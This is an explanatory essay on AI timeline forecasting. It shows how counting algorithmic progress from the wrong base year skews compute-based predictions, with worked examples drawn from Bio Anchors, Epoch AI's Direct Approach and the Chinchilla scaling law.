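# Double counting algorithmic progress when combining AI compute estimates from different years

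## How compute-based forecasts turn a requirement into a date

Some forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are based on computation. The forecaster estimates how much computation developers would need to train a system of a given ability, projects how much they will be able to afford each year, and takes the first year they can afford enough as the predicted date. Better algorithms make that date earlier because they let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so any estimate of the computation needed has to assume the algorithms of a particular year. A forecaster who takes an estimate that assumes 2022 algorithms and then lowers it to account for all the improvement since 2020 double counts the gains from 2020 to 2022, which makes the predicted date too early.

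Forecasters measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Because the totals are enormous and the estimates are rough, forecasters write them as powers of ten (1e24 is a one followed by 24 zeros) and measure gaps in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Growth of 0.5 OOMs a year means multiplying by about 3.2 each year.

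Most of these forecasts try to predict when transformative AI will arrive. The research group Epoch AI, in its *Direct Approach interactive model*, defines this as AI that, if widely deployed, would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The compute requirement is the amount of training compute that would be enough to produce such a system with the algorithms of a stated year, called the base year. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

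### The accounting rule

Call the requirement R_b, where b is the base year, and let a be the rate of algorithmic progress in OOMs per year. By a later year t the requirement has fallen to R_b × 10^(−a(t − b)). Let C(t) be the physical compute that someone could afford for a single training run in year t, which is the number of dollars they would spend times the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when C(t) is at least as large as the fallen requirement. In base-ten logarithms, with the algorithmic term moved to the left, that condition is

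log C(t) + a(t − b) ≥ log R_b

The left side is the logarithm of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year. The letter b appears in the count of years and as the label on R, and the rule holds only if both stand for the same year. The formula can be calculated even if the years differ, so a forecaster who assembles a model from separate parts has to choose a start year, the year from which the model begins to count algorithmic progress, that matches the base year of the requirement.

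Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, commonly called Bio Anchors, accounts for algorithmic progress by lowering the compute requirement each year and comparing it with physical compute. Epoch AI's Direct Approach keeps the requirement fixed and raises the compute instead. In its notation, transformative AI is achievable in year t if A_t × I_t × F_t > T, where A is the algorithmic multiplier, I the dollars invested, F the FLOP per dollar and T the requirement. In logarithms, this is the same inequality, with log A_t in place of a(t − b). The straight line a(t − b) simplifies both forecasts, since both have algorithmic gains level off at a ceiling.

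An amount of effective compute depends on a base year. Epoch AI defines effective FLOP as the physical FLOP that a given level of performance would take if algorithms did not improve, but this definition doesn't specify the year at which algorithms are held fixed. A figure such as "1e30 effective FLOP" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which year's algorithms it refers to. Growth rates don't need a base year. For example, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites figures on which affordable compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year.

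A compute requirement is also incomplete without its base year, the year whose algorithms it assumes. Suppose that algorithms improve by 0.5 OOMs a year, and that one forecaster publishes a requirement of 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms while another publishes 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. These requirements are equivalent, because two years of algorithmic progress account for the factor of ten between them. They also give the same date. Suppose affordable compute is 1e28 FLOP in 2028 and grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, reaching 1e30 in 2032. By then, the first forecaster adds twelve years of algorithmic progress, or six OOMs, and reaches the requirement of 1e36. The second adds ten years, or five OOMs, and reaches the requirement of 1e35 in the same year.

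### Bio Anchors and its 2020 base year

Bio Anchors is a good example because Cotra states the base year explicitly. The four-part draft report dates from July 2020, when Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's 2022 explainer splits the forecast into two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 architectures and algorithms, and how likely it is that anyone can afford that compute in a given year. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains the forecast in plain language. When Karnofsky wrote, training a model somewhat larger than a human brain on the hardest tasks people do would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast date is when the falling cost meets the growing amount that AI labs can spend.

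For the first question Cotra needs a way of getting from a brain to a training run. The main route is a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. K and α are constants fitted to experiments, and K·P^α is the number of horizons, or data points, that a model with P parameters must train on.

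Cotra works through a small case, a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Learning a game takes a person some hours, so H is put at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. The model should be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, which suggests an F of 1e11 and about 3e9 parameters. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8 it would need around 6.5e10 data points, and the product of the three factors is about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at the 1e17 FLOP per dollar that Cotra assumes. (The sum as printed has 1e11 in the place of the parameter count, but only 3e9 gives the stated answer.)

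For a transformative model, Cotra's central values are much larger, with F at about 1e16, ten times the estimate for the human brain, and P at about 3e14. The horizon length, H, is the most uncertain value, and Cotra regards anything from one second to several years as plausible. H is small if a model can learn what it needs from short stretches of experience, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. It may be a year or more if the model has to acquire abilities that natural selection tuned over whole generations, such as learning new skills efficiently. Cotra therefore splits the range into three hypotheses with median horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and 1 year, which give median requirements of about 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP. Three further hypotheses are based on the computation a brain does between birth and the age of 32 (the lifetime anchor), the amount of information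 in the human genome, and the computation done by all animal brains since neurons first evolved.

The base year, 2020, enters the forecast through the conversion from brains to machines. A forecaster who set the requirement equal to the brain's computation would get the same answer in 1980 as in 2020, despite four decades of research. Cotra sets F one OOM above the brain partly by judging how sophisticated architectures seemed as of 2020. The ratio of computation to parameters, which turns F into P, comes from the neural networks of the time, and K and α come from fits to existing training runs. Even the lifetime anchor, which bypasses the formula, includes an upward shift of about three OOMs, in part because the models of the time needed so much more data than a child does.

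Cotra also gives almost no weight to requirements below about 1e23 FLOP, because the largest training run of 2019, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about that much and was not transformative. Like the rest of the distribution, this lower bound is conditioned on 2020 architectures and algorithms. Cotra notes that distributions for later years would shift towards lower amounts, possibly below 1e23 FLOP.

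The base year is slightly imprecise. In discussing the genome anchor, Cotra takes "2020" to cover what researchers could design from the state of the art with two to five years of trying. The requirement therefore already allows for some development work, and it's hard to say how much of this a later reader would also count as algorithmic progress. On the other hand, the distribution leaves out a change that Cotra expects. Cotra thinks researchers will get better at breaking long tasks into short ones, making short horizons more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and says that a more accurate model would shift probability towards the short-horizon hypothesis over time. Cotra still treats the distribution as a 2020 quantity, and the forecast credits progress from 2020 on.

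### What Bio Anchors assumes about progress

Cotra forecasts the rate of algorithmic progress separately, in Part 4 of the report. In a passage that Alexander reprints, she writes, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main evidence is a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required halved about every 16 months.

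Cotra then assumes slower progress for a transformative model than for image classification, which is a narrow task with a clear benchmark that large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody can yet measure the cost of training a transformative model, so that cost can fall only as a by-product of other work, and it might not halve until researchers have solved several distinct problems (vision, language, motor control). Cotra leaves "massive room for judgment" here and expects many readers to choose other values. The adjusted halving times range from 2 to 3.5 years, and each hypothesis has a ceiling on the total gain by 2100.

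| Hypothesis | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Ceiling on total gain (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e28 | 3.5 | 2 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 3 | 2 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 | 3 | 3 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2 | 4 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 | 2 | 5 | 10% |

The remaining 10% of the weight goes to the possibility that every hypothesis is too low. The hypotheses that require more compute generally get faster progress and higher ceilings, on the view that a harder problem leaves more room for improvement. In the accounting rule, a halving every two years means a = 0.15 OOMs a year, and a halving every three years means a = 0.10.

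The medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the largest weight, illustrates how a requirement becomes a date. The report's spreadsheet starts in 2025 with $1 billion for the largest training run and 4e17 FLOP per dollar, so C(2025) is 4e26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's explainer, Cotra assumes that spending doubles every two years and the price of compute halves every two and a half. Together these add about 0.27 OOMs a year, which brings physical compute to roughly 3e31 FLOP by 2043. By then, algorithmic progress since 2020 has reached its ceiling of three OOMs, and a thousand times 3e31 is the 3e34 FLOP that the hypothesis requires. Cotra also limits spending to 1% of the largest economy's output, which delays the date by perhaps a year. Without any algorithmic progress, the date would fall in the 2060s.

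The spreadsheet starts in 2025, five years after the base year, so it has a separate line where the user accounts for how far each requirement has moved by then. The full forecast repeats the comparison across the distribution of requirements to get a probability for each year, with a median of 2052 that Cotra rounds to 2050. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that only the requirement is a distribution. Prices, spending and algorithmic progress are single guesses, so the final spread of dates does not reflect uncertainty about *a*.

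*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for large language models, which imply halving times of about six to eight months. At Cotra's two-year halving time, a requirement takes more than six years to go out of date by a factor of ten, but at eight months it takes a little over two. With the shorter halving time, forecasters can no longer be vague about the base year.

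Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach both rely on a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's size and training data to its performance. In Bio Anchors, this is the term K·P^α. Both forecasts therefore include the machine-learning progress reflected in their laws when they were fitted, though a reader could overlook this in Bio Anchors because it also draws on biology. Cotra's law reflects experiments available by mid-2020, which is consistent with a forecast that starts crediting progress in 2020. The law in the Direct Approach dates from 2022.

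## What a scaling-law estimate already includes

The Direct Approach estimates a compute requirement by extending a scaling law, fitted to a few hundred language models, to a much higher level of performance. A worse optimizer or messier data would have made every model score worse and changed the law's constants. The result is therefore the compute needed to reach that performance with the methods used to train those models, so the estimate's base year is the year of the training runs.

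### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the law that the Direct Approach uses. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text, and one of their three methods was to fit this formula:

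L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. These two penalties make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

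The law is usually named after Chinchilla, a model the team trained to test their advice. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the two penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which about 0.25 is reducible.

Training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, and for each budget one split between N and D gives the lowest loss. At that split both penalties shrink at the same rate as the budget grows:

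reducible loss ≈ 814 × (C/6)^(−0.154)

The exponent is αβ/(α + β), and the coefficient 814 follows from the other constants. Halving the reducible loss along this curve takes about 90 times as much compute.

### From a loss to a compute requirement

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out the Direct Approach in full. Its main assumption is that indistinguishability implies competence. If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good at the work as those scientists, because the expert would notice any shortfall. The paper illustrates this with chess. Suppose a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to recognise that the opponent is a program and not another grandmaster. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program must play at about grandmaster level.

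Loss is useful here because it measures how easily a judge could tell the model's text from human text. A model's loss on human text is the entropy of the text, which is how unpredictable it is in itself, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence per token that a person, not the model, wrote the text. Barnett and Besiroglu treat E as the entropy and the reducible loss as the divergence. This is only right if an unlimited model of the same type would predict text as well as the text's entropy allows. If the architecture has a built-in limit, such as a short memory for earlier text, E includes part of the divergence and the method misses it.

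The next step is to work out how much text a judge has to read. Suppose an ideal judge starts at even odds and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way. That takes odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average net evidence at the stopping point is 0.8 × 2.2, or about 1.76. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the expected length:

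tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / reducible loss

An ideal judge would need about seven tokens to recognise Chinchilla's writing. Human readers need more, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this length by a slowdown factor. The factor can represent a judge who updates too slowly on the evidence or one who notices only a fraction of it, since both give the same average. With a slowdown of 50, a judge would need about 360 tokens.

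Nobody had measured the slowdown factor when Epoch AI made its estimate. Epoch AI proposes an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Until then, it uses estimates from its staff, which have a median of about 53 and 15th and 85th percentiles of 10 and 290. The length of text that a transformative model must sustain is also a guess. Epoch AI bases it on a typical scientific paper, which it puts at 5,600 tokens, but its distribution has a higher median of about 21,000.

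With the two medians, the reducible loss has to fall to 1.76 × 53 / 21,000, or about 0.0044, roughly one fifty-fifth of Chinchilla's. Solving the curve for C shows that this requires about 1e35 FLOP.

That figure is very sensitive to both guesses. If the text must be ten times longer, the reducible loss must be ten times smaller. Reducible loss falls only as C^(−0.154), so this requires 1/0.154, or about 6.5, more OOMs of compute. Judges who are ten times slower lower the requirement by the same amount. The range for the slowdown factor alone therefore covers more than nine OOMs of compute. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 walk-through of the method, reports a test of this on Epoch AI's interactive model. Making the required text ten times longer moved the median date for transformative AI from 2033 to 2057.

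Barnett and Besiroglu, like Cotra, account for the training runs that developers had already tried. The largest run at the time used about 1e25 FLOP, so Barnett and Besiroglu shift probability away from compute requirements below or slightly above that amount.

The algorithms of a particular year affect the derivation almost entirely through the constants of the scaling law. The length of a scientific paper and the skill of its readers are also inputs, but they don't depend on machine-learning research.

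### Improvements already in the constants

A compute requirement based on this law already includes the benefit of the methods used in the fitted runs. The fitted models are all dense transformers. Nearly all large language models are based on the transformer, a network design published in 2017, and a dense transformer uses all its parameters on every token. The team trained the models on MassiveText, a DeepMind collection of mostly web pages and books. They also matched the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly the size of the training steps shrinks, to the length of each run, because a schedule more than 25% too long made the results noticeably worse. For Chinchilla itself, they replaced the Adam optimizer with its variant AdamW, which gave a lower loss.

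It also includes a better balance between model size and data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. By this rule, someone with ten times more compute should use most of it for a larger model and train on less than twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens, or between one and two tokens per parameter.

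Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which in practice means around 20 tokens per parameter. They attribute their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to learning-rate schedules. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through long runs. Those losses were higher than shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached, which contributed to the conclusion that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. To test their own finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60%.

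The Direct Approach assumes the best split of compute between model size and training data at every budget, so its requirement of 1e35 FLOP depends heavily on the Chinchilla paper's discovery of that split. If a developer kept to the 2020 growth rates for model size and data, the data penalty in the Chinchilla law would shrink only as C^(−0.076), where C is training compute. Text ten times longer would eventually require about 13 orders of magnitude more compute, instead of 6.5. A forecaster who lowers the requirement to account for all algorithmic progress since 2020 counts the rebalancing twice, along with any other improvement from those years that the Chinchilla runs used.

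*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget. But developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. This takes more training compute to reach the same loss than the curve indicates.

### Improvements the law leaves out

The law can't include anything researchers found after the team trained its models, and it also leaves out some methods that already existed. Hoffmann and colleagues mention mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and models that look up passages in a database as they write, but the fit includes neither. One version of database lookup had the same effect as about ten times more training text. "2022 algorithms" therefore means the methods used in one set of runs, which were good but didn't include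 everything known in 2022.

Mixture-of-experts models are one example of later progress that reduces the compute needed. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that they reach better performance than dense models with less training compute, though there were no clear measurements of how the two compare at scale until a January 2025 paper. A developer who switches to them can meet the requirement with less than 1e35 FLOP. Better data and training recipes found since 2022 also lower the compute needed. It is correct to count these gains from 2022 on, because a forecaster who left them out would predict too late a date.

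Under the accounting rule, this credit is a multiplier. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* supports this, arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute needed without changing how performance scales with compute. If so, the exponent in the Direct Approach stays the same, and a requirement of 1e35 FLOP falls by the same number of orders of magnitude each year as a requirement of 1e30 FLOP.

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future models and training methods should aim to raise α and β. If α and β rise, the savings will be larger for distant targets than for near ones. No single annual rate will then describe algorithmic progress, though the gains would still count only from the base year.

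### The 2024 re-fit

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fit the data badly. They didn't have the measurements, so they recovered them from a chart in the original paper, using the colour of each point to work out that model's loss. They then fitted the same formula to the 240 usable runs they had recovered.

The original fit in the 2022 paper had looked wrong in several ways. Its constants imply that the best ratio for a model like Chinchilla is about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20, which their other two methods supported. The reported uncertainty was also so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of the paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding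 them up. Rounding added to the error, since the paper gives β as 0.28, while the more precise value in its source files is 0.2849.

| | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Exponent of reducible loss on compute | −0.154 | −0.178 |
| Extra compute for text ten times longer (OOMs) | 6.5 | 5.6 |
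| Requirement in the worked example (FLOP) | 1e35 | 3e32 |

The new exponents make the curve steeper. Text ten times longer now costs about 5.6 OOMs instead of 6.5, and the requirement in the worked example falls by about 2.6 OOMs. Convergence Analysis put the new constants into a notebook that Epoch AI had published with the method. The median requirement fell from about 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044. (The notebook's assumptions differ somewhat from those of the interactive model, which gives earlier dates. The page for the interactive model also prints A as 306 instead of 406.4. If the simulation uses that figure, it lowers the requirement by about 0.4 OOMs.)

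The re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues doesn't change the base year. It was published in 2024, but it uses losses from the 2022 paper, which later algorithms can't have affected. A forecaster who dated the requirement to 2024 and counted algorithmic progress only from then on would leave out two years of gains.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the 2022 paper leaves some doubt about how many parameters each model had, with counts differing by up to 15%. They refitted the law using three different parameter counts and found no meaningful change in its constants or in the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

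A more serious problem for the Direct Approach is that it extends the curve to 1e35 FLOP, about eleven OOMs beyond Chinchilla. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the formula itself is slightly wrong because it treats model size and data as independent. When they fitted it to smaller runs of their own models and predicted larger ones, the average error was about 5% of the loss, against 0.7% for a formula that lets model size and data interact. On another group's models, the errors were closer, at 2.5% and 2.3%. Even the smaller errors are a problem here, because the loss of a large model is around 2, so a 2% error is 0.04, while the worked example depends on a reducible loss of 0.0044.

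Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to models described in 2025 and 2026, which used newer training recipes. A requirement calculated from their constants would have a later base year, so someone who used them in the Direct Approach would have to start crediting progress from that year, even though the formula dates from 2022.

### Upper bounds and internet text

The method gives a soft upper bound on the compute required, which is a less direct estimate than the worked example suggests. A model that writes like a scientist is good enough to do science, but a model could do science well without writing like a person, just as a strong Go program can beat people while playing in a different style. In a review of the method, Nuño Sempere describes its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed. Epoch AI's interactive model allows for this by moving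 every requirement two sevenths of the way towards 1e25 FLOP, measured in OOMs, so the worked example's 1e35 becomes about 1e32.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted their law to general text, mostly from the web and books, while the Direct Approach is about scientific papers. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that a scaling law applies only to the distribution of text it was fitted to. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that the exponents are similar across many kinds of data, and suggests correcting for the difference by adding, for example, two OOMs to the requirement. There is some support for this in Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that the best split between model size and data was nearly the same when they trained on computer code, but that is little evidence of how much harder scientific writing is to imitate. With an allowance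 for the type of text, Epoch AI's article puts the requirement below about 1e35 FLOP "using 2022 algorithms", although the page for its interactive model refers to 2023 algorithms.

Even such a loose estimate belongs to a particular year, because both corrections change only the size of the requirement. One concerns how good a model has to be and the other what kind of text it has to produce. If a forecaster lowers a 2022 requirement from 1e35 to 1e32 FLOP, the new figure is still the compute needed with 2022 methods. At 0.5 OOMs of algorithmic progress a year, it falls to 1e31 by 2024, just as the original would have fallen to 1e34.

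However, a correction can itself include future algorithmic progress. Epoch AI lowers its upper bound because "a more efficient means of automating high-quality reasoning may be developed" than training models to imitate people. If that method was already available in 2022, the lower figure is a better estimate for that year. If researchers had not yet invented it, the forecast counts some future progress twice, once in the lowered bound and again in the yearly improvement of algorithms. Epoch AI doesn't specify how much of its adjustment depends on methods that didn't yet exist.

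## What happens when progress is counted from the wrong year

The accounting rule shows how far a predicted date moves when a forecaster counts algorithmic progress from the wrong year. With base year b, transformative AI becomes affordable in the year t when

log C(t) + a(t − b) = log R_b

A forecaster who counts from year s instead of the base year b replaces a(t − b) with a(t − s), which equals a(t − b) + a(b − s). The extra term, a(b − s), doesn't depend on t, so the forecaster adds the same amount of false progress to effective compute in every year, including the base year, when the correct amount of progress is zero. If algorithms improve by 0.5 OOMs a year, counting from 2020 with a 2022 requirement adds one OOM.

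To convert this into years, let c be the growth of affordable compute in OOMs per year. Effective compute grows by a + c each year, so the false progress makes the predicted date too early by

shift in years = a(b − s) / (a + c)

If a and c are both 0.5, the two-year overlap between 2020 and 2022 makes the date one year too early.

For each year of overlap, the shift depends only on a/(a + c), the share of the growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms. If algorithms provide half of the growth, each year of overlap moves the date by half a year. The requirement and the size of today's largest training run don't appear in this formula, so the shift is the same whether transformative AI takes 1e30 FLOP or 1e36. As long as growth is steady, the shift can't be longer than the overlap, and it would equal the overlap only if compute stopped growing altogether.

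The same formula applies when the start year is too late. In that case, b − s is negative and the predicted date is too late. This would happen if a forecaster dated the re-fitted Chinchilla law to 2024 instead of 2022.

### A worked example

Suppose transformative AI requires 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and the largest training run of 2023 used 1e25 FLOP. Suppose also that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and effective compute grows 10.7-fold. These inputs are illustrative. The growth rates are cited in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and a later section discusses where such rates come from.

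In 2023, developers are seven OOMs short of the requirement. Growth by a factor of 10.7 a year is 1.03 OOMs a year, so closing the gap takes 7/1.03, or 6.8 years, until about 2029.8. By then the largest run uses about 6e28 physical FLOP, and algorithms are about 1,750 times as efficient as in 2023. Multiplying the two gives the required 1e32.

Now suppose the forecaster counts algorithmic progress from 2020. A factor of three a year is 0.477 OOMs a year, so the three extra years add 1.43 OOMs, a factor of 27. The gap in 2023 then appears to be only 5.57 OOMs, which takes 5.4 years to close, so the forecast date becomes about 2028.4, which is 1.4 years too early.

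In 2028.4, the largest run would use about 1e28 physical FLOP, and algorithms would be about 380 times as efficient as in 2023. Together these give 3.7e30 effective FLOP, and the requirement is 27 times larger. The forecaster has made up the difference by counting improvements that were already part of the 2023 algorithms when the requirement was estimated.

If the forecaster had instead started counting in 2026, three years too late, the gap would have seemed to be 8.43 OOMs and the date would have been about 2031.2. That is 1.4 years after the correct date.

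With slower algorithmic progress, the error is much smaller. According to the same article, earlier forecasters expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year and effective compute to grow 3.6-fold. At those rates, the correct date is about 2035.6. Counting algorithmic progress from 2020 adds only 0.34 OOMs and gives 2035.0, about seven months earlier. The overlap is still three years, but algorithms provide only a fifth of the total growth, compared with nearly half before.

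### The same error in the units of compute

A forecaster who counts progress from the right year can still make this mistake by measuring the largest training run in the wrong units. Suppose a source lists the 2023 run at 2.7e26 effective FLOP because it measures effective compute relative to 2020 algorithms. Comparing that figure to a requirement of 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms counts the factor of 27 twice.

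*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) avoids this ambiguity by attaching a year to the unit. The report extends Bio Anchors to study how quickly AI will go from doing some cognitive work to doing nearly all of it. It explains 1e36 effective FLOP as the equivalent of 1e36 FLOP used with 2020 algorithms. In its example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

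The forecaster can correct the worked example by counting progress from 2023, or by keeping 2020 as the start year and multiplying the requirement by 27, to 2.7e33 FLOP. Both corrections give 2029.8 if the forecaster uses the same growth rate throughout. Changing the start year is safer because the forecaster doesn't need to know what the requirement would have been with 2020 algorithms.

It isn't clear how to measure algorithmic progress. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) asks which is larger: the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match the performance of 2024 algorithms, or the compute that 2024 algorithms save in matching the performance of 2020 algorithms. The two amounts differ if an improvement saves more at large scale than at small scale. Converting a requirement for transformative AI back to 2020 would take a third amount, the extra compute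 that 2020 algorithms would need to reach a level that no one had reached with either set of algorithms. The error is easier to calculate because it doesn't depend on how algorithms actually improved. The forecaster added exactly a(b − s), and removing that amount gives the forecast that the 2023 requirement supports.

### When growth changes

The formula assumes steady growth. If growth varies from year to year, the shift is the time a correctly counted forecast takes to cover the last a(b − s) OOMs before the requirement. The same amount of false progress therefore causes a larger shift if growth has slowed by then.

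Growth in training compute may slow. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training compute grows 3.55-fold a year while funding increases, but would grow only 1.4-fold a year once funding levels off and developers have to rely on hardware getting cheaper. At the slower rate, it would take 22 years to repeat the roughly 2,000-fold growth the paper projects for 2022 to 2028.

Electricity could also limit growth. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data centre campuses that companies have already discussed building by 2030 could support training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. A network of data centres across the United States might support runs of up to 2e30 FLOP. The 6e28 FLOP run in the worked example is within these limits, but at the same rate of growth, runs would pass 2e30 FLOP less than three years later.

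The table applies two slowdowns to the worked example, both starting in 2028. In the milder one, compute grows 1.4-fold and algorithms still improve threefold each year. In the more severe one, total growth falls to 0.3 OOMs a year, about the same as 1.4-fold annual growth in both compute and algorithms.

| Growth | False progress (OOMs) | Date counted from 2023 | Date counted from 2020 | Shift (years) |
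|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 3×, effective compute 10.7× | 1.43 | 2029.8 | 2028.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms 1.3×, effective compute 3.6× | 0.34 | 2035.6 | 2035.0 | 0.6 |
| As in the first row until 2028, then compute 1.4× and algorithms 3× | 1.43 | 2031.0 | 2028.7 | 2.3 |
| As in the first row until 2028, then 0.3 OOMs a year in total | 1.43 | 2034.2 | 2029.4 | 4.8 |

In the last row, a three-year overlap makes the date nearly five years too early, because algorithms improved by 0.477 OOMs a year during the overlap, while total growth near the predicted date is only 0.3 OOMs a year. The shift is longer than the overlap whenever total growth near the predicted date is slower than algorithmic progress was during the overlap.

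Slow growth at the end does not by itself make the double-counting error large. In a simple version of Davidson's model, the effective compute of the largest run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first. Growth then falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year, because developers can't keep raising the share of the world's AI chips that they use for one run. Davidson assumes that algorithmic efficiency has been doubling only every 2.5 years, or 0.12 OOMs a year, so a three-year overlap adds 0.36 OOMs. At the slower growth rate, that equals about 0.9 years of growth, whereas 1.43 OOMs of false progress would equal 3.6 years.

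Davidson also lists predicted dates for different requirements, which show roughly how far an OOM moves the date in a complete forecast. Under Bio Anchors, raising the requirement from 1e33 to 1e36 FLOP moves the date from 2043 to 2050, and raising it to 1e39 moves it to 2062. Each OOM therefore adds a little over two years in the lower range and four years in the upper one. One reason for the difference is that in Bio Anchors, spending on the largest run grows by only 3% a year after it reaches about $200 billion. False progress has the same effect as lowering the requirement, so the same mistake would make the predicted date too early by more years when the requirement is high.

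The effect can vary even within one forecast, since most forecasts give a range of dates. Epoch AI's interactive model puts the median date for transformative AI at 2029 and the 90th percentile at 2084. It gives an 85% chance by 2050 and 91% by 2100, so only 6% of the simulations reach the requirement during the second half of the century. By then, most sources of growth have reached their limits, and spending can grow no faster than the world economy. Adding an OOM would move the median only a little, but it could move the latest dates by decades and allow some simulations to reach the requirement this century that otherwise wouldn't.

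### When AI speeds up its own development

Growth could also speed up as AI takes over more of the research, and developers might then cover the last 1.43 OOMs in a few months. Whether that would make the error negligible depends on what causes the faster growth.

The error shrinks if faster growth begins in a particular calendar year. But in Davidson's full model, when it begins depends on effective compute. As the largest run grows, AI can do more of the work of designing chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster still. Davidson estimates that this shortens the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them by a factor of about 2.5. In a model of this kind, false progress also makes faster growth start earlier.

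Suppose that in the worked example, growth rises from 1.03 to 3 OOMs a year once effective compute is within two OOMs of the requirement. If progress is counted from 2023, the first five OOMs take 4.9 years and the last two take eight months, so the date is about 2028.5. If progress is counted from 2020, the slow period covers only 3.57 OOMs and takes 3.5 years, while the fast period still takes eight months, so the date is about 2027.1. The shift is 1.4 years, the same as with steady growth, because the double counting shortens only the slow period. At the final speed, 1.43 OOMs would take less than half a year.

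### Ceilings have a base year too

The ceiling on algorithmic progress is also relative to a particular year. Suppose a forecaster believes that algorithms can improve by five OOMs beyond their 2020 level. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they gain 1.43 OOMs by 2023, which leaves 3.57. A forecaster who applies the full five OOMs to a 2023 requirement counts the first 1.43 OOMs twice.

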